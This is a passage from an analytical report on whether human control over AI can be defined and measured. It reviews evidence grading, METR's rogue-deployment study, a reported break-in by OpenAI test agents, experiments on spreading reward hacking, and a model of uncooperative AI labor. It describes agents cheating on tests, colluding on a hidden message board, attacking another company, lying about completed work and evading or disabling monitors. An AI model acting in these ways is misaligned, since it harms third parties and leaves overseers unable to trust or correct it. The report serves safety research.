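Under a definition this broad, people lose control all the time. Chin and colleagues accept this and think nobody has absolute control. The interviews and definitions in *Signals in the Noise* raise the same difficulty, since a chatbot getting around one of its safeguards technically counts as a loss of control.

Chin and colleagues separate small losses of control from large ones by asking who lost control, and of which goals. In their example, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York. The crew could therefore have lost control of the compartments and the ship without losing control of the passengers' safety.

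This works well for a ship because everyone knows who the passengers are and roughly what they want. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Defining loss of control as humanity never again being able to set and achieve its most important goals would fail the third test for a parameter, because that is very nearly the definition of an existential catastrophe. If small failures count as loss of control instead, P(L) is already 1, and the modeller has to estimate the total risk directly.

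The framework is more useful for studying how small failures become large ones. Suppose the city has three food distributors and needs only one of them to work. Each loses control of its deliveries on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once every 2,700 years (0.01³ is one day in a million). If every failure comes from an AI service that all three use, they fail together about once every 100 days.

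Each distributor fails equally often in both cases, so the danger wouldn't show up in any one distributor's record. Shared failures are a realistic worry because, according to a 2025 estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A modeller could keep the narrower definition of control and add the spread of failures as a separate input. This would keep much of the broad definition's usefulness without counting every late delivery as a loss of control.

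### Control as a property of the whole arrangement

Some safety engineers also look beyond the individual machine. When Barrett and colleagues propose examining the whole structure of controllers, actions and feedback around an AI system, they rely on a method called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
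2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask what would happen if the controller didn't give it when necessary, gave it when unnecessary, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these mistakes might occur.

Barrett and colleagues apply this to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. Staff who can pause the AI might leave it running after it starts making mistakes, or pause it when it is working well and miss a real threat. They might also pause it an hour late or restart it too soon. Barrett and colleagues expect mistakes of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid, because AI can act much faster than the people in charge.

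The agency could miss a bomb even if every part did its job. Suppose the AI reads a million messages a day and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, the rate its designers promised. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day, and the analysts can read 500, as their managers expected. After ten days, 5,000 alerts are unread, and analysts reading them in order would take another ten days to reach a new alert about a real bomb. A second agency with the same AI and enough analysts to read 1,100 alerts a day could read every alert on the day it arrived. A controllability score for the AI alone would be the same for both agencies, although only the second could respond in time.

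Even a score for the whole agency would go out of date. Barrett and colleagues point out that control often gets worse over time, because people become complacent when nothing goes wrong or don't notice that the system has changed. They may relax the rules after a few quiet years that were due to luck. Several weaknesses can build up before one event exposes them all. Regular audits can find some of them earlier.

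None of this rules out a numerical estimate. The controllability classes in the car standard depend on the fault, the driving situation and the people involved, and engineers still find them useful. A modeller could estimate the chance of failure for each important arrangement of people and AI, then combine the estimates, as long as somebody kept them up to date. STPA would help list the possible failures, but it doesn't supply their probabilities.

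It is also unclear how much the method can reveal about catastrophic risk. Barrett and colleagues studied only one simple arrangement, in which people supervise a system containing AI during normal operation. They left out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and cases where nobody is clearly in charge. They don't try to solve alignment, and they know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to find every danger. If advanced AI turns out to be uncontrollable, no arrangement would be adequate, but they suggest the analysis could still be useful because designers might learn from it that they shouldn't build the system. If the analysis found no problems, that would be much weaker evidence that they should build it.

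### Misuse and misalignment by autonomous agents

The formula for total risk requires a modeller to decide whether people have lost control in each scenario. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, suggests abandoning the closely related distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who misuses an AI agent tells it to do something harmful by itself, and the agent may then behave just as it would if it had chosen the goal. Ngo calls the talk a provocation, but he supports his suggestion with several similarities between the technical problems.

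| Work on misalignment | Similar work on misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with it |
| Detect an AI that is hiding a plan to change its behavior later | Detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an AI change its behavior |
| Stop one AI from sending another a hidden message that makes it do harm | Stop a person from jailbreaking an AI |

Ngo thinks it often matters more who is involved and how powerful they are. For example, if the worst biological weapons come from governments, the case against publishing powerful models is weaker, because governments will have the AI anyway and publishing the models might help everyone else defend themselves. A misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

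He proposes the term *misaligned coalition* for a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. He argues that outsiders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. The term fits Kastner's story about the CEO, who can't be sure whether his AI is serving him or using him. A modeller who counted coalitions could include the plot without settling that question.

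The distinction still matters for prevention. The invented figures at the end of the last section put the risk from AI takeover at 8 percentage points and the risk from seizures of power at 3, for a total of 11. If better monitoring stopped half of the plots of each kind, the total would fall to 5.5. A rule that several people must approve important orders might stop half of the human plots and none of the others, which would reduce the total only to 9.5. A model with only the combined figure couldn't show why the second measure helps less. Developers can also retrain an AI, which they can't do with a CEO or a terrorist, and the threat of prison might deter a CEO but not an AI.

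Ngo stresses that the threats differ greatly between actors, so a single probability for all misaligned coalitions would fail the fifth test for a parameter. The category also leaves out gradual disempowerment and wars between legitimate governments, since neither requires an illegitimate grab for power. Agreeing on what is illegitimate may also be as hard as agreeing on who is in control. The category is most useful for planning how to detect and contain a plot that has already begun.

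### Whether more control is always better

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. His argument, which Chin and colleagues mention, challenges the usual assumption in discussions of AI risk that more control is better. People generally admire self-control but condemn someone who tries to control another adult completely. Controlling an AI system could count as self-control if the system is an extension of its user. Complete control would be much more troubling if the system were a person, or even just represented one.

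Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. His main worry is that a robot that looks and behaves like a woman and obeys every order symbolizes something people rightly find repugnant. But leaving such a robot uncontrolled might be dangerous. He therefore recommends that developers avoid making humanlike robots unless they have a strong reason, such as using them in therapy.

In a 2023 reply, the philosopher Vacek argued that nobody needs *complete* control. Even a jealous husband doesn't want to decide how often his wife blinks. People want considerable control over AI, and having that much control over another person is often acceptable. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but can't choose the pupil's friends, and an employer may insist that staff do their work properly but can't choose their religion. Vacek leaves open whether controlling an advanced humanlike robot would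 be more like being a reasonable employer or a toxic partner.

Control can predict catastrophe just as well even if Nyholm is right that people shouldn't always want more of it, and a modeller can use it as a variable without recommending anything. The argument matters more to someone who uses the model to choose a policy, because the policy that gives people the most control could have a moral drawback that the model leaves out.

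Vacek's comparison with employment covers much of what people need for safety, including giving instructions, checking work and stopping it. It fits retraining less well, because an employer can dismiss a worker with dangerous values but has no right to rewrite those values, whereas rewriting an AI system's goals is one of the main ways developers hope to correct it.

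## Whether control can be measured

A modeller who accepts the concept of control still needs a number for it. The car industry gets one by counting drivers in a simulator. For AI, researchers have tried formulas, reviews of experiments and investigations of real break-ins. Some of these measure *capability*, meaning what an AI system can do, and some measure *inclination*, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Others measure the strength of safeguards, or people's ability to recover when the safeguards fail. An estimate of human control needs all four measures.

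### An early attempt to grade systems

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, proposed replacing vague talk of superintelligence with measures of capability, generality and control. They illustrated these with a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits that the agent can't leave. A grid's difficulty is the chance that an agent moving at random would fail.

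An agent's capability is the area under the curve of its success rate plotted against difficulty, and its generality is how steeply that curve falls. An agent that solves every grid up to a difficulty of 0.5 and none above it has the same capability as one that solves half the grids at every level. The first is more general because its curve falls more steeply, and people can rely on it for all the easier tasks.

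Control measures how predictable the agent's route is. It equals the highest possible *entropy* minus the agent's actual entropy, where entropy measures how spread out the agent's visits are. In a grid of 16 squares, an agent equally likely to be in any square has the maximum entropy of 4 bits, so its control is 0 bits. An agent that divides its time equally between four squares has an entropy of 2 bits, so its control is 2 bits.

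Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk of falling into a pit, because a predictable agent seldom strays from a successful path. But they count control only in grids where the agent nearly always succeeds. An agent that falls into a pit has failed, so the risk in those grids is low regardless of control. An agent that always walked straight towards the goal would have high control and would fall into every pit in its way.

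The grid also contains no person, and the control being measured is the agent's own. That control can be high when human control is low, since a train without brakes is very predictable even though people can't stop it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that deliberate behavior does not guarantee people's safety if a system's aims conflict with it, and they offer their formulas only for this toy example.

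### Grading the evidence on eight properties

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Risto Uuk and colleagues grade other people's experiments instead of proposing a new measure. They looked for eight properties that writers on AI takeover consider necessary for it. Two of these are reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score the system's work, and situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what situation it is in, including whether somebody is testing it.

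They chose 19 studies, some of which covered several properties, and made 25 assessments. Each assessment considered three kinds of validity:

- *Construct validity*: does the experiment measure the property it claims to measure? A model that deceives people after a prompt strongly encourages it to may just be following instructions.
- *Content validity*: does the experiment cover the whole property? A test of persuasion might include only short debates with strangers.
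- *External validity*: would the result hold outside the experiment?

Three authors independently rated each kind as reasonable, as a reason for caution, or as insufficient, and they used the majority rating. A single "insufficient" rating made the evidence *speculative*. Otherwise, mostly "caution" ratings made the property *weakly plausible* if the study supported it and *weakly implausible* if the study counted against it. With at least two "reasonable" ratings, the property was instead *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property, and repeated the process with hypothetical raters who were stricter or more generous.

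| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
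| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, so weak evidence would get the same grade whether the event was likely or unlikely. A modeller therefore can't turn it into a value for P(L).

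The evidence on reward hacking shows why the grades are low. In a study by Denison and colleagues, models trained on a series of increasingly easy-to-cheat tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward without being trained to. Further training didn't eliminate this behavior, but it was rare, occurring less than 1 percent of the time, and it followed training that developers might never use in practice. The studies of self-preservation relied on artificial crises in which a harmful action could be the only way for a model to protect its goals.

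The ratings are somewhat uncertain. The three raters were unanimous on 60 percent of the 75 scores. But 79 percent of all ratings were "caution", so raters choosing at random in the same proportions would have been unanimous about 49 percent of the time. Uuk and colleagues point out that nearly all the disagreements were by one step, and that a statistic designed for such lopsided ratings shows substantial agreement.

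The eight properties are not combined into one estimate because nobody has a validated model of how they interact. That interaction affects the overall verdict. If every property is necessary, a system without situational awareness couldn't cause this kind of loss of control, however deceptive it was. The property with the least support would then matter most, and it is the only one on which strict and generous raters reach opposite verdicts.

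The review covers models released up to mid-2025. Its finding on situational awareness looks out of date, since Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models regularly recognize tests. The review also leaves out passive loss of control. In the hypothetical port that can no longer run without AI, the AI would need none of the eight properties except perhaps some agency.

### Whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment

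In early 2026, METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

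The agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. Wiblin (2026), in a video about the research, describes a test in which models had to separate 16 effective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. The best models did little better than chance. With only 32 strategies, though, the test could rule out great skill but not modest skill. A model would need about 22 right answers to show clearly that it wasn't guessing, and one that was right 60 percent of the time would get that many only about one time in five.

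As for inclination, agents often cheated or misled people when tasks were hard. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken flagrant action to gain long-term power. It did find that agents have a more mundane reason to take extra computing power, since they may fail a task if they run out.

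To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. He had an advantage over a real AI because nobody monitored his notes. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had covered those notes. Wiblin reports the researcher's estimate that a badly misaligned model might get away with any particular action but would be caught within days or, at most, weeks.

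A model can be likely to get away with any one action and still be likely to get caught eventually. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each action, its chance of catching at least one is 51 percent after 14 actions and 95 percent after 60. This assumes that each action gives the monitor a fresh chance, which would stop being true if the model's first successful action disabled the monitor.

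METR's confidence about recovery depends heavily on the agents' poor strategy and stealth, so it may no longer be justified as the agents improve. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Less than two months after METR published its findings, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) describes this as the first confirmed public case in which AI models carried out an entire attack on their own against an organization that had no part in their test.

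METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators found during six days at OpenAI, where they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 joined an attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

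The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they expected a second check to disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. They broke into another company to look for clues about how to beat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put the check in place.

The investigation is most informative about inclination. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had falsified actions, apparently as small experiments.

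The 90 percent figure applies to agents that had already found the message board, where most discussion was about cheating. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehavior, because most of the agents may never have had the same opportunity.

The agents were clearly capable of breaking into computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

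METR didn't assess the safeguards or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI (2026) says its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off some protections for the test, and METR thinks those protections would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's products. It is still good evidence about the conditions in which companies test new models, which matter because every dangerous model will go through testing first.

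The incident also gives two measurements of the power to recover. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI took longer. Its agents set up their main message board on July 8, but the internal alert that led OpenAI to them came on July 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it later admitted that earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

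OpenAI took eleven days to notice and one day to identify its agents. This fits METR's earlier conclusion, which was about hiding from an *active* investigation, because no one was investigating during the first eleven days. Access to a monitoring tool's credentials is worrying for the same reason, since an agent that could interfere with monitoring might delay the start of an investigation.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

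Agents may have joined the attack partly because others had. Vaid (2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

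The results below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |

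Someone who tested this model on its own would conclude that it rarely cheats, while a company that ran the same model in teams might find that it nearly always does. A figure for a model's inclination, like one for its controllability, is incomplete without the circumstances in which it was measured.

Even a small change in the instructions had a large effect. In teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that didn't read it.

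The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. If the reviewer caught those cheats at the same rate, about 0.2 percent of all submissions would be cheats that it approved. The company would then have good control over the work it accepted but much less over how its agents behaved.

Warnings from honest agents worked best early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the system hadn't yet marked a cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30 percent of agents were cheating three rounds after the first agents saw the cheat, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

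Cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. But when an agent started a new problem within the same conversation, it cheated 70 percent of the time if it had seen a cheat accepted and 32 percent if it hadn't.

About 80 percent of the agents in the study were the same model, and all the tasks were of one kind. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although with 84 cases its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. Which models cheat most may also depend on the experiment, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

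### What the evidence measures

None of this evidence covers all four parts of control equally well.

| Evidence | Capability | Inclination | Safeguards | Power to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Main subject | In part | No | No |
| METR on rogue deployments | Yes | Yes, mostly on hard tasks | Yes, tested most closely at one company | A judgment, based largely on agents' weaknesses |
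| Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes, for agents already looking for ways to cheat | Only those active during the test | Yes, for one incident |
| Vaid | Very little | Yes | Yes, reviewers and warnings | Only reversing an acceptance |

On Stix and colleagues' scale, the Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation. The known damage is far below their threshold of about $1.4 billion, and people stopped the attack. But deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, and this one was not that easy, since the attack lasted for days at one company while the other didn't know its agents were responsible. A small rogue deployment of the kind METR described would probably also be a deviation, unless the agents used it to do something much worse. Vaid's agents did no real damage, so at most they showed how deviations could spread. None of these cases reaches bounded loss of control, let alone strict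 loss.

### Two limits on measurement

Strict loss of control has never happened, so nobody can check whether any of these measurements predicts it. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. If an event has the same chance every year, four years without it rule out only yearly chances above 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes from small ones because similar processes cause both. Small AI incidents may be a poorer guide to a strict loss of control. People usually end a small incident soon after they notice it, while a strict loss would require AI to succeed even after people had noticed and fought back. The number of small incidents could stay level while AI got much better at overcoming human resistance.

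Researchers can't safely close this gap with more realistic experiments. The most convincing test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn that responsible research may never produce high-grade evidence about the most dangerous abilities, even if the abilities are real.

The second limit is that a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If a model would break a rule in 10 percent of real situations but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, testers would see it break the rule in only 1 percent of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make them more confident in the 1 percent figure without correcting it.

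The error can also go the other way. A model might recognize an artificial crisis as a story and play the villain, and Uuk and colleagues say that the self-preservation studies can't rule this out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face correctly treated their situation as a test, and they behaved badly to get a good score. A modeller therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the result just from knowing that a model can recognize tests.

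People who measure control may have to rely on the AI they are measuring. METR had far too much material to read in six days, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't be sure it would have noticed a lie.

### What people can track

People can still track several quantities without waiting for a catastrophe:

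- *Time to notice and time to stop.* These should be separate, because better monitoring shortens the first and better shutdown procedures shorten the second.
- *The share of planted violations that monitors catch.* A company can show its monitor examples of misbehavior that it made itself and count the misses. Wiblin says companies weren't yet doing this at scale to check whether a model would report on itself.
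- *Rule-breaking on a fixed set of hard tasks, alone and in groups.* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 and 10 percent for its two predecessors. The exact rate would be different on another task, but the rise is worth knowing about.
- *The largest rogue deployment that could survive an investigation.* METR designed its assessment so that it could repeat it every six months.
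- *How well an organization works without its AI.* The port could switch its system off for one day a year and count the ships it managed to unload. This would be a measure of passive loss, which all the evidence above leaves out.

Re-auditing old models with new methods could show how much of a change in audit results comes from the method. A trend is easiest to interpret when the models, the tasks and the amount of monitoring don't all change at once.

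Figures for how long incidents take to notice need particular care, because they include only the incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose a company has found ten incidents, each after three days. It then improves its monitoring and discovers an eleventh that had gone on for 60 days. Its average time to notice rises from 3 days to about 8, even though its monitoring is better.

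## Whether control behaves as one variable

Even if people could measure how often AI systems misbehave, how much of the misbehavior monitors catch, and how quickly developers fix it, someone building a risk model would still have to decide whether to combine those measurements into one number. Models that treat loss of control as a single event combine them from the start, because they represent control only by the probability of that event. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model in which the modeller instead enters several rates and calculates from them whether people keep control.

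The model covers only whether the AI that builds the next generation of AI will mostly cooperate with human oversight.

### Cooperative and uncooperative labor

The model divides the work of building new AI between people, cooperative AI and uncooperative AI. Cooperative AI makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative AI makes them harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. For example, an agent that hides flaws in its successor's training data may help produce a successor that does the same.

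Tasks, rather than whole systems, are classified as cooperative or uncooperative, so if a model misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks, only those tasks count as uncooperative. Strictly, a task counts as uncooperative only if a good enough later audit would flag it and the behavior tends to pass itself on to later systems.

Human labor stays fixed while AI labor grows, so people matter less and less. EleutherAI estimates that AI currently speeds up AI development by about 20 percent, so AI labor starts at one fifth of human labor.

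Three processes then change the uncooperative share:

- *Leakage* is uncooperative work that people or cooperative AI produce by accident, for example by rewarding the wrong thing in training. Nothing leaks the other way, because careless mistakes seldom make AI more cooperative.
- *Self-propagation* is uncooperative work producing more uncooperative work.
- *Finding and fixing* removes some of it. People and cooperative AI have to find a problem before they can fix it.

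On the central estimates, people and cooperative AI find 50 percent of misbehavior and have fixed 56 percent of what they found, so they have found and fixed 28 percent of the total. The share they find can fall because there is more AI to watch and because uncooperative AI may evade the monitors. The model combines all such evasion into one quantity and doesn't describe particular methods.

### The equation

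With slightly simpler symbols than the original's, the uncooperative share changes as follows:

u′ = γ × [(1 − O) × G ÷ F − u]

G = k × c + j × h + r × u

F = c + h + r × u − d × O × G

G is the new work that would be uncooperative if nobody fixed anything, and F is all new work, both relative to current AI labor. The other symbols are in the table.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
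| u | Uncooperative share of AI labor | 5% at the start |
| u′ | Rate at which u changes, per 2.7-fold growth in AI labor | Calculated |
| c | Cooperative share of AI labor (1 − u) | 95% at the start |
| h | Human labor divided by AI labor | 5 at the start, halving whenever AI labor doubles |
| k | Leakage from cooperative AI labor | 0.062 |
| j | Leakage from human labor | 0.062 |
| r | Self-propagation of uncooperative labor, relative to cooperative labor | 1 |
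| O | Share of misbehavior found and fixed | 0.28 at the start |
| d | Share of the intercepted work that is lost instead of becoming cooperative work | 0.7 |
| γ | Speed at which new work replaces old, relative to the growth of AI labor | 1.75 |

In the first equation, the uncooperative share moves towards the uncooperative fraction of *new* work. At the starting values, the share is 5 percent and that fraction is 5.1 percent, so the share hardly changes. If human labor disappeared and nothing else changed, 8 percent of new work would be uncooperative, and the share would start to rise.

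In this calculation, people leak as much as AI does, so replacing them with AI doesn't add leakage. But people initially do five times as much work as AI, which dilutes what existing uncooperative AI passes on. As AI takes over the work, this self-propagation matters more, so EleutherAI predicts that observed misbehavior will start to rise unless developers put more effort into finding and fixing it.

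### A simplified steady state

The simplified version below is this report's own. It assumes that no human labor remains (h = 0), uncooperative labor reproduces as well as cooperative labor (r = 1), fixing problems destroys no work (d = 0), and O stays constant. F is then 1, and the share stops changing when:

u = (1 − O) × [k × (1 − u) + u]

Solving for u gives:

u = (1 − O)k ÷ (O + (1 − O)k)

With leakage of 5 percent, the result depends heavily on how much misbehavior people find and fix.

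| Share found and fixed (O) | Long-run uncooperative share (u) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |

Leakage is the same in every row, but in the last row uncooperative work builds up to six times the leakage rate because people remove so little of it in each generation.

The formula also helps explain the published long-run share of about 25 percent. With the central values for leakage (0.062) and fixing (0.28), it gives 14 percent. Setting d to 0.7 raises this to 16 percent, because most of the intercepted work no longer becomes cooperative work. The rest of the rise comes from changes in O. As the uncooperative share grows, less cooperative labor goes into monitoring and more evasion undermines it, so O falls from 28 percent to 19. A modeller who measured O today and treated it as a fixed property of AI would therefore predict 16 percent instead of 25.

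### What the model predicts

The central result of 25 percent is a share of work, not a probability of losing control. EleutherAI regards anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, says that small changes can push the central path into a full takeover. Solving the published equations gives one tipping point, at a rise in self-propagation of between 3 and 4 percent. Beyond it, more uncooperative work leads to less fixing, which leads to more uncooperative work, and the uncooperative share never settles below 100 percent. But the model is meant for a world where cooperative AI is far ahead, and its creators don't think it can meaningfully distinguish a high stable share from a takeover. The tipping point is therefore better evidence that the model's result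 is fragile than that such a small rise would cause a takeover.

The next table lists single changes that would keep the long-run share below 10 percent.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | About 30% lower |
| More monitoring | About 3 times as much |
| Faster fixing | About 6 times as fast |

Even instant repairs wouldn't bring the share below about 8 percent, because nobody can fix a problem before finding it. Improving only the human side, for instance by making human developers less likely to cause leakage, doesn't change the long-run share, because human labor becomes a negligible part of the total.

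On the central path, AI labor overtakes human labor after about a year, with no abrupt change at that point. The uncooperative share crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after the crossover and 20 percent more than five years after it. People hand over control gradually, so a modeller who asks experts for the year it happens may be asking for a date that doesn't exist. *Signals in the Noise* also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. However, the change is gradual partly because of the assumption that the rates stay constant. A sudden jump in leakage would make the failure sudden too.

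EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain rates, and the uncooperative share ended below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. It then checked whether people could tell early on which kind of run they were in from only the misbehavior they would observe.

| When people check | Runs that end well if observed misbehavior is at or below today's level | Runs that end well if it is above today's level |
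|---|---|---|
| AI labor equals human labor | 60% | 29% |
| AI labor is five times human labor | 79% | 22% |

This is a useful warning sign, but it is often wrong. At the first check, 40 percent of the reassuring runs still end badly. The percentages also imply that about two thirds of the runs that end well show more misbehavior than today, so those runs would set off false alarms.

Safe and unsafe runs can look alike because people see only part of the misbehavior. By today's estimate, the true rate is 5 percent and people find half of it, so they observe 2.5 percent. If the true rate doubled to 10 percent and the share they found fell to a quarter, they would still observe 2.5 percent. For every safe run, there was an unsafe run whose observed rate stayed indefinitely within two percentage points of the safe run's.

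A sudden change is easier to notice than a gradual one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI takeover, a new model, Agent-4, turns against its developers. EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9. Observed misbehavior then rises sharply for a while, because the new uncooperative AI needs time to build up evasion. Developers would have to make monitoring and fixing about 30 times as productive to hold the share just above 10 percent. A second simulation reaches the same near-total takeover with constant leakage of about 0.47 and no obvious warning, but only if people already miss 93 percent of misbehavior today, a higher rate than EleutherAI thinks likely.

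### Where the numbers come from

The best evidence is for the rate of observed misbehavior. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8 percent of an older model's work and 1.6 percent of a newer model's. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them reasons to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. The central estimate of 2.5 percent is in the middle of these figures.

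To get the true rate, the modeller has to know how much misbehavior people miss. In experiments, monitors caught about 30 to 90 percent of agents that were hiding a side task, depending on what the monitors could see. The central estimate is 50 percent, which gives the true rate of 5 percent. The modeller then estimates leakage by assuming that this rate is roughly stable today and calculating how much leakage would keep it there.

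The estimate of how fast problems get fixed comes from Anthropic's reports on its models. Scores for misaligned behavior on the same audit halved about every four months from one model to the next. Some individual problems improved much faster. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in 3.7 percent of its summaries of flawed coding work, compared with 27.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, released after these estimates were made, regressed slightly on overall misaligned behavior.

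Self-propagation has the weakest estimate, which is also one of the most important. Nobody has measured it in a way that gives a single rate, so EleutherAI starts by assuming that uncooperative labor reproduces exactly as well as cooperative labor. It says that this estimate, the one for leakage from AI, and several others rest on "weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments", and that better evidence could easily overturn them.

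The repeated runs are weighted toward uncooperative labor, though. They draw self-propagation evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, so 70 percent of the draws give uncooperative labor an advantage, and more than 60 percent are above the central path's tipping point. The share of runs that end well, 35 percent, therefore depends partly on that choice of range, and a modeller shouldn't use it as the probability of keeping control.

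The model's assumption that all of today's misbehavior propagates itself is an even larger source of uncertainty, since most of it currently doesn't. *Gram* attributes many of its cases to overeagerness, such as getting carried away with role-play, which needn't affect later models. If only a tenth of misbehavior propagates itself, the long-run uncooperative share falls from 25 percent to about 1.5 percent. The assumption is a rough allowance for future AI that spreads its traits more effectively, and it could be right, but it changes the result more than most of the measurements do.

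### Auditing old models again

The model predicts that new audits of an old AI system will find misbehavior that earlier audits missed, because audits keep improving while the system can't change.

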